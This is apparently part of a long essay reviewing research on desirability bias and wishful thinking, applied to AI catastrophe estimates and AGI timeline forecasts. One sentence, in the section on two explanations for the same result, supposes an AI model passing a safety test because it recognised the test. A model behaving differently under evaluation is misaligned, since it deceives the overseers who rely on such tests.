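Support for the biased-guessing account has weakened somewhat in the last few years. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, had 147 people predict the colour of a square that a computer would pick at random from a two-coloured grid. They analysed the predictions with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that builds until it reaches one of two thresholds. Wanting a colour started the total closer to that colour's threshold, so participants needed less evidence to predict it. It also made them more readily take what they saw as support for that colour.

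An earlier experiment also suggested that wanting an outcome makes people expect it. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, people watched a stream of televisions and telephones and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory, having a reason to prefer one of the two. They concluded that they were in the desirable factory 53.7% of the time, which was slightly too often, and they needed to see fewer items to reach that conclusion than the other one. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, found that people adjusted their election forecasts more after welcome evidence than after unwelcome evidence.

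If people misread evidence in their own favour, their likelihood judgments should show some bias too, because those judgments rest on the same evidence. The small effect in contests and the larger one in the obstacle race fit that, as does the near-zero effect with cards, since people don't have to interpret "four in ten". So the biased-guessing account seems right about why desire affects predictions much more than probability judgments, but it seems to understate the bias in how people read ambiguous evidence.

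More evidence can reduce desirability bias, however. In *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, Strueder, Looi and colleagues (2026) let some participants search for information and gave it to others. The searchers' preferences influenced what they looked for and how long they kept looking, but their predictions were less biased the longer they searched. Overall, they were about as biased as the others. Follow-up studies suggest that the link between longer searches and smaller bias may come partly from when people choose to stop, so it doesn't prove that reading more makes a person less biased.

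### Forecasts of AI

"Will AI go well?" asks for an outcome prediction, and the experiments suggest that wishes will influence the answer most in people who think it could go either way. Suppose two people both privately think there is a 45% chance that it will go well. The one who hopes for a cure for her sister may say yes, and the one who has no such hope may say no. A pollster would record a disagreement about the future, even though both people think a good outcome is equally likely.

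The measured effect of wishes is weakest on likelihood judgments, which include catastrophe estimates and timelines stated as a date by which the odds are even. The largest gap Price found among his darts players was about 10 points, as between 45% and 55%, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. If a wish had the same effect on the odds of an AI catastrophe, the parent who said 25% would have said 18% with the opposite wish. To bring the parent down to the other reader's 2%, the opposite wish would have to change the odds by a factor of 16, which is about the effect Marks found in children who were playing for points and answering yes or no.

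Desirability bias may still affect estimates of AI catastrophe, because many of these estimates are hunches expressed as percentages. Hinton called such numbers wild guesses. In the last of the 2010 experiments, the same students showed the bias when they gave a hunch on a sliding scale but not when they gave a statistical assessment. An estimate that someone has built up from separate steps, each with a stated reason, should be less prone to the bias than one given on request, though nobody has compared the two for AI.

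The other reason is that AI forecasters are more like the people who watched the obstacle race than those who counted cards. They have known for years that they would have to give a forecast, and most have had a side for just as long. They don't have a known proportion of marked cards to work from. They also make many small yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a paper is convincing, a good number of which are close calls. Small errors in these judgments can multiply, as in the chain of four 12% biases. The laboratory participants saw all their evidence within a few minutes, so they had little opportunity to build up such a chain.

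## Does the effect grow with fear, ambiguity and distant questions?

People in the card games and toy car races mostly stood to win or lose a dollar or a snack, and they usually learned the result within minutes. An estimate of AI catastrophe concerns an event that could kill everyone the forecaster knows. It rests on evidence that experts interpret in opposite ways, and it may never be checked against an outcome. If fear, ambiguity or delay increases desirability bias, the tiny effects that psychologists found on likelihood judgments could be a poor guide to the size of the bias in p(doom) estimates.

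### The price of a comforting belief

The economic idea of anticipatory utility suggests why these differences should matter. A person who dreads an event feels better at once if she believes it is less likely, but a false belief leads her to make worse decisions. She does best to shift her belief towards comfort until the harm from shifting it further would outweigh the added comfort.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, turn this into an equation:

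b = p − (σ × q × Z) ÷ (M + 2λ)

Here p is the probability that she is in danger, on an honest reading of the evidence, and b is the probability she ends up believing. Z is how bad the harm would be, q is the chance that it strikes if she is in danger, and σ is how much she suffers from dreading it. M is the reward for an accurate belief, and λ is the mental strain of believing something other than what she saw, which is greater when the evidence is clear. She shades her belief only so far because each further point of optimism brings the same relief, while the lost reward and the mental strain grow with the square of the error.

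Suppose, for illustration, that p is 25%, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 10. She then lowers her belief by 10 points, to 15%. If the harm were twice as bad, her belief would be 5%. If the harm stayed the same but the bottom rose to 20, because the reward for accuracy was larger and the evidence was clearer, her belief would be 20%.

For an ordinary person, the possible harm from AI is about as bad as it could be, and the evidence is murky. A mistaken belief about the risk has almost no practical consequences for her, since she will pay the same mortgage whether she thinks it is 2% or 25%. Taken literally, the equation implies that nearly everyone should have convinced themselves the risk is zero, but plenty of people haven't. Perhaps dreading the harm in advance doesn't bother them much, or something else raises their estimates, or the equation is wrong about what limits wishful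 thinking. Experiments can test that last possibility.

### Threatened shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,114 people, then a fifth with 600. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam wore an electrode on one wrist that could give a shock they had rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers could not affect the shock, and accurate answers could earn them up to €20.

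A participant who cared only about the money would report what she saw. If a wish for comfort also influenced her beliefs, she would miss more of the threatening patterns than the harmless ones, so the gap in accuracy measures the bias. Participants got 72.3% of the harmless patterns right and 68.6% of the threatening ones.

The other experiments ran online and threatened people's money. The gap below is accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

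| Experiment | People | Threat | Task | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | electric shock | tilt of one striped patch | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | losing £0.10 or £5 | tilt of one striped patch | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | losing £1 | general tilt of eight patches in a row | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | losing £1 | whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | 8.5 |
| 5, half the people | 300 | losing £0.50 | tilt of one striped patch | about 14 |
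| 5, the other half | 300 | missing a gain of £0.50 | tilt of one striped patch | about −5 |

The average gap across the first four experiments was 8.3 points. This is not trivial, since radiology researchers celebrate improvements of a few points in how accurately doctors read mammograms. However, Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying the figure to other settings.

Participants in the first experiment also stated how confident they were, and the bias in these likelihood judgments was about as large as the bias in their yes-or-no answers. In the card games, by contrast, wishes hardly affected stated probabilities. But the bias was small on both measures. On average, people put the chance that they had just seen a threatening pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%.

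The bias grew with ambiguity, as the equation implies. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Harder patterns also produced more bias in the next three experiments. The size of the stakes had much less effect. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 raised people's anxiety from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be chance.

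In the first three experiments, raising the prize for accuracy by factors of up to 200 led people to take longer and say they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate and no less biased. In the dots task, however, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, and the larger prize reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time, against 73% for those who never did, and showed little bias.

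Engelmann and colleagues therefore revised their model so that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. If that is right, the prospect of extinction need not produce a larger bias than a £5 loss just because it is worse, and a prize for accurate forecasts would help only where forecasters can gather more evidence. Someone predicting METR's next measurement can study the previous ones, which is a bit like counting dots, but someone estimating the risk of extinction this century has no comparable evidence to study.

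The researchers also tested other explanations. If fear simply made people less accurate, they should have done better with no threat than they did on average across threatening and harmless patterns. Their accuracy was almost the same in the dot experiment, and only 2.7 points higher without a threat in the second. Some participants might have believed that their answers caused the losses, but the 81% who correctly said their answers didn't were about as biased as the rest.

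The fifth experiment bears most directly on whether hope or fear drives wishful thinking. Half the participants began with £16 and lost 50p whenever a bad pattern appeared. The others began with nothing and gained 50p whenever a good pattern appeared. Both groups expected to end up with about £8, but only people facing losses showed wishful thinking. Those facing gains were slightly pessimistic, perhaps because they were hedging, since a person who answered "no gain" would receive an accuracy bonus if right and the gain if wrong. Earlier experiments by economists had mostly offered gains, which may be why their results were mixed.

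In these experiments, fear lowered people's estimates of danger, which matches the row of the motives table for people who avoid painful beliefs. Hope for a benefit did not lower them, which fits Thaler's finding that pleasant news about the world is not enough to distort judgment. On this evidence, a person who is frightened of AI should be more prone to underrate its dangers than one who is excited about cures, which fits poorly with both camps' accusations.

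People also differed consistently in how biased they were, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a person's bias in one half of the rounds and in the other half. Most showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the reverse. People who agreed with statements such as "I spend lots of time imagining what could go wrong" tended to be less wishful, though the link was clear only among those who had found the instructions easy. AI safety research involves a lot of imagining what could go wrong. If this trait is partly what draws people into the field, their estimates may be less wishful than other people's without exaggerating the risk.

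Like AI, the laboratory threats were frightening, ambiguous and beyond the participants' control, but participants judged each pattern in under a minute, and any shock or loss came within eight seconds of their answer. Engelmann and colleagues say that nobody knows whether a longer wait would change the bias. The best evidence on delay comes from a 2022 experiment by Christoph Drobner, described in Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026). Participants leaned towards good news when they expected no immediate answer, and were neutral when they expected one. That supports Krizan and Windschitl's idea that the prospect of being proved wrong restrains wishful thinking. It also suggests that estimates of extinction are more biased than forecasts for next month, but one experiment isn't enough to estimate how much more.

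The evidence on ambiguity is less consistent than the results with dots and stripes suggest. Qiao also reports a 2025 study by Hu and Papadokonstantaki, who gave people feedback about themselves and varied how much they knew about its reliability. Participants favoured good news most when they knew how reliable the feedback was, and not at all when its reliability was ambiguous. People may respond differently to a pattern that is hard to see than to a source whose reliability is unclear, and AI forecasters face both kinds of ambiguity.

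### How people take welcome news

Forecasters revise their estimates as news arrives, so a small bias in each revision could matter more than a bias in any single judgment. This is difficult to study because people usually want what they already expect. A reader may accept a reassuring paper because she likes its conclusion or because it fits what she already believed.

The 2016 US presidential election offered a way to separate desirability bias from confirmation bias, because many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win. For them, a poll that put Clinton ahead was bad news that confirmed what they expected. Tappin and colleagues recruited 900 Americans, about half of whom expected their preferred candidate to lose. Participants placed a pointer between the two candidates' names to show who they thought would win. They then read a randomly assigned passage, with a chart,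 that presented the polls as favouring one candidate, and placed the pointer again.

People moved further towards the evidence when they welcomed it, whether or not it matched what they had expected. Evidence that matched their expectations moved them less than evidence that didn't, mostly because many had already put the pointer close to one end and had no room to go further. Among the 370 who had room, the median move was 3.1 points towards welcome evidence and 0.7 points towards unwelcome evidence. Trump's and Clinton's supporters were about equally biased once the researchers excluded people who had started out almost certain.

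Those changes are small, and they may not all be bias. A Trump supporter who thought the polling companies leaned towards Clinton had a reason to discount a poll that favoured her. But supporters of both candidates showed the bias, so this explanation works only if each side distrusted the polls that favoured the other.

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe but hopes to be wrong is like a Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win. The findings on the election suggest that such a person should respond readily to good news. Ng's account of alarmists who become locked in implies that their estimates rise more easily than they fall. The comparison counts somewhat against Ng, but few Trump supporters had spent ten years publicly predicting their own side's defeat, and the vote would soon settle the matter.

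More research has examined how people revise their estimates of their own risk of misfortune. In the standard experiment, participants estimate their chance of an event such as a burglary, learn how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate their chance again. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and others found that people revise their estimates more after good news, meaning a rate below their first estimate, than after bad news.

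Critics, including Shah and colleagues in 2016, argue that a rational person could produce much the same pattern. For example, a woman might think that 40% of people get a certain illness and put her own risk at 25% because she has never smoked (made-up figures). The experimenter then tells her that the true rate is 30%. The usual scoring counts this as bad news because it is higher than 25%. But it is lower than the 40% she had assumed, so if not smoking still halves her odds, her own risk falls to about 18%. She would look like an optimist because she lowered her estimate after supposedly bad news, even though she made no mistake.

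Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, had already tried a scoring method that avoids this problem. They asked 32 people to estimate their own risk and the average person's risk for 80 misfortunes. When the researchers defined good news by comparison with the estimate for the average person, people still revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad. Their estimates of the average person's risk seemed to show the same pattern, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's starting estimates and how often each kind of news came up.

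Shah and colleagues applied several methods of analysis to five experiments and found no optimistic updating, though they considered every available method flawed. Defenders of the effect replied that the bias reappeared once they corrected faults in those experiments. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compares people directly with Bayes' rule and indicates that they generally revise their beliefs too little.

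For AI forecasts, the finding about the average person's risk matters more than the dispute. An estimate of AI catastrophe concerns everyone, so this finding is the part of the research closest to p(doom), and here the bias disappeared even in its proponents' own work. The finding rests on 32 young adults, all with low scores on a depression questionnaire because earlier studies had found no optimistic updating in depressed people.

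It is also unclear whether small biases in how people revise their beliefs grow or shrink as they read more. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, people guessed which factory they were visiting, with rewards for being right and as much time to watch as they liked. They still mistook 31% of the bad factories for good ones and 25% of the good ones for bad. The researchers concluded that participants gave welcome items more weight throughout. They warn that this bias could grow as evidence accumulates, whereas an initial lean toward the welcome answer would have faded. In Strueder and colleagues' experiments, however, people who searched longer were less biased.

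### When two explanations fit the same result

Much evidence about AI has two possible explanations. For example, a model may pass a safety test because it is safe or because it recognised the test. Qiao had 193 students at Purdue University judge a simplified version of such a case.

The computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and separately tossed a coin to decide whether the urn came from Cart A or Cart B. It then drew a ball. The student saw the ball's colour and estimated the chance that it came from an urn marked X. In one problem every urn held 20 balls, and the numbers of purple ones were:

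| | Urn X | Urn Y | Total purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Cart B | 7 | 17 | 24 |

If the ball is purple, the right answer is 49%, because all four urns were equally likely and 21 of the 43 purple balls are in an X urn. But a student might ask which cart explains a purple ball better, settle on Cart B, and forget about Cart A. She would then say 7 out of 24, or 29%. If she settled on Cart A, she would say 14 out of 19, or 74%.

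Each student made 27 such judgments when the urn didn't affect their pay, and 27 when X paid about 13 cents more than Y. Students could also win a prize for accuracy. Qiao used the neutral judgments to classify 132 students as weighing both carts, 33 as choosing the one that fitted best, and 28 as ignoring the ball and keeping the starting odds.

Wanting X raised students' average estimate of its probability by 1.7 points. The rise was 0.5 points among those who weighed both carts, which could be chance, and 8.4 points among those who chose one. Qiao's explanation is that a slight preference can change which cart seems to fit better, which makes the whole estimate jump. Seven students had given almost exactly the single-cart answers to the problem above, and when X paid more, six of them switched to roughly the answers that the other cart implies.

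An 8-point effect from 13 cents is striking, but it comes from 33 people. When Qiao allowed error rates to differ between groups of students, the classification put 63 people in the one-cart group and the effect fell to 4.9 points. Qiao also expected the bias to be largest where the carts fitted almost equally well, but the results did not clearly show this.

The experiment was abstract, the odds were on the screen, and nobody was frightened. But its structure is closer to AI forecasting than a card-drawing task is, because the same observation can be good or bad news depending on the explanation. If the result carries over, wishes should have little influence on forecasters who keep both explanations of a safety test in mind, and much more on those who settle on one and reason from it. Sempere's habit of giving each method of estimating risk some weight would then protect against bias as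 well as error. Students with more extreme opinions on economic questions were also more likely to choose a single cart, so people at either end of the p(doom) range may be more prone to this bias.

### Fear that raises an estimate

Fear lowered estimates in the shock experiments, but other researchers have found that it can raise them. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed people an unambiguous visual display of an event's probability. People still judged the event more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral. Critics of AI alarm need this pattern, called a severity effect, to support their argument.

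Harris and colleagues did not conclude that severity distorts belief itself. Somebody could control the event in their experiment, and in such cases underestimating the probability can do more harm than overestimating it. A father who isn't sure whether the chance of his toddler falling into the garden pond is 5% or 15% may as well say 15%, because an overestimate means he buys a fence he didn't need, while an underestimate may mean he loses the child. Szilard used the same reasoning when he insisted on assuming that a nuclear chain reaction would happen.

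This suggests a way of reconciling the two sets of results, though nobody has tested it. Engelmann and colleagues' participants could do nothing about the shock, so optimism brought them relief and did little harm. Optimism is much more harmful to someone who can act on a warning, because it makes them less likely to act. Engelmann and colleagues propose testing whether a chance to avert the harm, at some cost, would reduce wishful thinking. If it did, AI safety researchers and officials would tend to overestimate the danger and bystanders to underestimate it, even if both groups were equally afraid. A safety researcher's high estimate might then be a sensible basis for precautions but a poor measure of how often such disasters happen.

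In *Losses Loom More Likely Than Gains*, Bilgin (2012) instead argues that people imagine losses more readily than gains, which makes losses seem more probable. This is a reason to suspect that a mother who keeps picturing AI killing her children will overrate the chance of it. The effect can occur even when nobody can prevent the loss, so it competes with the comfort that Engelmann and colleagues describe. Which is stronger may depend on how long a person dwells on the danger. Participants who have at most eight seconds to worry about a shock have little time to picture it vividly, whereas some people have been reading detailed stories of AI takeover for years.

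A person can also overrate the dangers of a technology because she dislikes it, without dreading anything in particular. People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is useless, although dangerous technologies often survive because they are useful. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) found that this pattern grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. They also gave participants information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, and found that opinions of the other shifted to match. They concluded that people judge both risks and benefits by a general feeling of liking or dislike, a shortcut known as the affect heuristic.

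A person's general feeling about AI could plausibly shape their estimates of both its harms and its benefits. Someone who resents customer service chatbots, or the companies that sell them, could rate extinction more likely and medical benefits less likely. Someone who likes AI could do the reverse. Surveys would then show a link between attitudes and risk estimates, which some would describe as wishful thinking and others as dread.

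The affect heuristic fits committed AI worriers less well. Russell thinks AI could destroy us, yet he has put its value at 14 quadrillion dollars. Someone who judged both risk and benefit from a single feeling would rate one high and the other low. Both of Russell's judgments follow from his belief that machines will become extremely capable.

### Experts and the futures they prefer

Students and online volunteers have little training in forecasting, and expertise might protect people from these biases. The closest evidence comes from Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts estimates the probability of future developments, sees the group's answers, and estimates again, usually over several rounds. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six such studies. Panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they found desirable than to neutral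 ones, and lower probabilities to those they found undesirable. The difference shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

Delphi panels are in some ways the closest setting to AI forecasting, because the panellists gave probabilities for real, uncertain developments. But the studies didn't assign the panellists' preferences, so the pattern shows only a correlation between preferences and expectations. The shrinking gap is also hard to interpret, because experts who move towards the group's estimate may be less influenced by their own wishes or may only be adopting the group's. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, list desirability bias among the problems that affect panellists' first estimates, and the bandwagon effect among those that arise when they see one another's answers.

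Ecken and colleagues add that decisions may suffer most when a panel shares a strong preference. Averaging cancels individual biases only if they point in different directions. Almost every panellist wants to avoid extinction, so if that wish lowers their estimates of its probability, a larger panel won't correct the bias.

Researchers may also build their preferences into their methods. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments on how academics judge one another's work. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists, and left-leaning reviewers ranked it higher if it concluded that the activists had greater well-being than other students. In the other, Norwegian researchers judged a study's design more favourably when its conclusions were left-liberal. Both experiments use Outcome Switching designs,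 which have the weakness that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand identified.

Borjas and Breznau's own data avoid that problem because the researchers they studied produced results themselves. In an earlier project, 158 researchers in 71 teams had received the same data and been asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, they said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

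Borjas and Breznau found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report that it increased support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to report the reverse. The raw average estimates were close, at 0.014 and −0.019, but the gap grew to 0.085 after they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and experience, which is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. A combination of five choices, such as whether to count immigrants already in a country or those arriving each year, explained about two-thirds of the gap. Other participants, who reviewed the methods without seeing the results, rated the methods of teams on either side lower than those of moderate teams.

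The finding has not held up well. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the figures but traced them to what they call a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. When those estimates are restored, the effect is no longer statistically significant. They also ran 84 versions of the analysis. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the effect was indistinguishable from zero in all but the original analysis and two close variants of it.

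In their reply, Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism and point out that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, and nobody had assigned the teams their politics. An association that depends on how one codes four teams is too weak to support a claim about researchers in general. (It doesn't show that they are unbiased, either.)

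The question is still worth asking about AI, because people who model timelines face similar choices. They have to decide which benchmark to extrapolate, whether to give recent progress more weight, and when a shortage of chips or electricity will slow it down. A forecaster could defend each choice and still combine them in a way that produces the date she wanted. A study could test for this by giving several dozen teams the same METR measurements, asking beforehand what each team hopes for, and logging every model the teams try and abandon. Borjas and Breznau had no such log, so they could not tell whether anyone had kept trying models until they got a result they liked.

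## Do AI timelines follow what forecasters want?

People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, so if wishes bias timelines, the bias should be detectable in those predictions. Unlike most wishes, the wish not to die implies a deadline. Someone who hopes AI will save her from dying needs it to arrive before she would otherwise die, and her age gives a fair idea of when that will be.

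### The latest convenient date

Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seems to have noticed the pattern first. She collected all the public predictions she could find that people would copy their minds into computers, and plotted the predicted dates alongside the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The two matched in every case. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the editor of Wired, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and Joel Garreau, who wrote a book on radical technologies. The law holds that favourable predictions about technology tend to fall at the latest date still within the predictor's lifetime.

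The evidence for the Maes-Garreau law was thin from the start. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept Maes's data. Kelly also did a small search for predictions of a "singularity", a sudden runaway acceleration of technology. It supported only the weaker claim that many people expect one in their lifetimes.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on 257 statements about AI that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Ninety-five gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year by which the predictor gave even odds of it arriving, and had to interpret phrases such as "during this century".

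For 55 of the predictions, the researchers could estimate how long the predictor would live, so they compared the predicted date with the expected year of death. Under the law, the differences should cluster around zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of it. If the differences were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would fall in that window by chance. In an earlier post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong had found 6 of 37 predictions (16%) in the same window.

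AI Impacts also checked the law by correlating people's ages with the number of years they expected to wait for human-level AI. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted human-level AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years, a 70-year-old would predict a wait of ten, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation. This analysis used a later version of the same database, so its agreement with the first test is not independent evidence.

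Another finding from the 2012 paper was based on an error. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that knowing about AI didn't help people forecast it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently taken a column labelled "expert authority" to show who was an expert, when it recorded how a person had arrived at a date. Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which doesn't affect their test of the Maes–Garreau law because that test depended on ages.

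### What a null result on age leaves open

The null result is evidence against the influence of only one wish, the wish to escape death, and it may not be decisive even there. AI Impacts points out that this wish is supposedly what gives rise to the Maes-Garreau law. Copying a mind into a computer might let someone escape death fairly directly, while a machine that matches human workers would not. Maes could therefore have been right about mind-copying even though the law fails for human-level AI.

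There is no reason to expect other wishes to vary with age. A 35-year-old and a 60-year-old who both own shares in an AI company would both like it to succeed within ten years, so a correlation between age and forecasts would not reveal their bias. People who dread AI would prefer it to arrive long after they are dead, and if the database includes some of them, their forecasts could hide a bias among people who hope for AI.

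Forecasters can also have a career motive. Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Forecasters who say twenty years get credit for working on something that matters soon, and will probably have retired or moved on before anyone can prove them wrong. In the data, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The spreadsheet error scrambled the two groups that make up this total (21 of 62 and 13 of 33), but it doesn't change the total.

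The age data also fit poorly with the career motive. A 30-year-old who wants to retire before the predicted date needs it to be about 35 years away, while a 60-year-old needs only five or ten. If forecasters were protecting their careers in that way, older people would give nearer dates, and they hardly do. People may just say "twenty years" when they think something is possible but can't see how to do it.

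### Who gives the early dates

Predictions differ much more between groups of forecasters than they do with age. Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by field in an analysis that Grace published with her correction. Of the predictions from researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. Half of the predictions from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists were for more than 75 years ahead.

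The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI did. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* offers several explanations. The main one is selection, since people who already expect human-level AI soon are more likely to take up AGI research. AGI researchers may also have thought harder about the question and know something the others don't. A third explanation is that their work gives them a reason to want an early date.

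AI Impacts leans towards selection as the explanation for the two-decade gap, but accepts that it can't rule out expertise. It treats the gap as roughly an upper limit on the bias. The database has only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

If selection explains why AGI researchers forecast earlier dates for AGI than other people do, they already expected it early when they applied for their first jobs. If the job instead made them want AGI and that wish shortened their timelines, their dates should have moved earlier after they joined, compared with those of people who applied but did something else. A university could test this by asking every applicant to its AI doctoral programme when they expect AGI, and asking again five years later.

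The record of public predictions skews toward early dates even if no forecaster is biased. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a researcher who searches the books will record their predictions but miss those of people who expect it in the 2080s and have no reason to bring it up.

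Unusual opinions are also more likely to be published than ordinary ones, and someone who expects AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The database counted his side of the bet as a prediction but left out his opponent's.

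Surveys are less affected by this, because people don't need a striking opinion to answer one. AI Impacts therefore compared the two kinds of evidence and found that public statements gave earlier dates than surveys, by less than ten years.

Changes in forecasters' timelines may be better evidence on this question than the timelines themselves. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that only one of the forecasters it follows, Benjamin Todd, moved his timeline earlier in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their timeline moved it earlier. People's hopes and financial incentives don't usually reverse within a few months, and these forecasters don't all want the same thing. News about AI is a better explanation for the shift, though forecasters who read one another may also influence each other's timelines.

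### What a change of wording does

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Dietterich and others criticised, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Other researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116.

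A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well, and they don't know what causes it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering particular jobs may have made automation look harder.

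The format of the question also mattered. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance within fixed numbers of years, such as 10 and 20. On the question about tasks, researchers given the first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. The formats were assigned at random, so both groups had the same hopes and fears on average, and these can't explain the difference.

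The survey also allows a rough estimate of how much wanting AI could shift a forecaster's timeline. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, a rise of about two percentage points a year. In Price's darts experiment, the largest effect of wanting an outcome was 10 points. If hoping for AI raised someone's probabilities by that much, the year by which she gives AI a 50% chance would come about five years sooner. The shift could be somewhat larger, because the curve probably flattens as it approaches 2047.

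| What differed | Gap in the date |
|---|---|
| "Every task" or "every occupation" | 69 years |
| AGI researchers or other AI researchers | about 20 years |
| Asking for years or asking for odds | 17 years |
| Survey in 2022 or in 2023 (tasks) | 13 years |
| First degree in Asia or elsewhere (tasks) | 11 years |
| Public statements or surveys | under 10 years |
| A 10-point effect of desire (calculated) | about 5 years |

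A finding that optimists expect AI five years before pessimists is weak evidence that desires shape forecasts, unless both groups answered the same question in the same format. The 11-year difference in forecasts by place of education is also hard to interpret. Asia-educated researchers may be more enthusiastic about AI or may have learned different things about it, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

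The wording effects don't rule out bias among the researchers, however. Someone with a firm estimate wouldn't double it because the question asked for odds instead of years, so many respondents were presumably producing a hunch on the spot. In laboratory studies, hunches are the judgments most influenced by wishes. The survey shows that desire could easily have affected the dates, but not how much it did.

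The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) also reports timelines calculated from researchers' estimates of how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Someone who says it has covered a quarter of the distance in five years implies another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 for the direct question about tasks. If a wish for early AI had strongly affected the direct answers, they would probably have been earlier than the projections. But a researcher who is proud of her field could also exaggerate how far it has come, which would shorten the projection.

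### Their own jobs

The survey covered one subject in which respondents had an obvious personal interest, their own work. When asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last for machines to master, these computer scientists most often chose something in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). They gave even odds that a machine could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042, 19 years after the survey.

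Computing has been among the first kinds of work to change. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Anthropic was producing more code per person, and a smaller share of its new technical staff were juniors. Lifland and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though that may be too early.

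The researchers surveyed in 2023 underestimated how soon AI could replace them, and they made a similar mistake about other people's work. They put a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) links to a Quanta report from September 2026 that AI had solved one, less than three years after the survey. Few of the respondents can have had much pride invested in how long mathematicians would remain unbeaten, and a general failure to foresee how fast AI would improve explains both errors. It is still plausible that the researchers were protecting their self-image when they forecast their own replacement, because in Thaler's experiments news about people's own performance biased them more than pleasant news about the world did.

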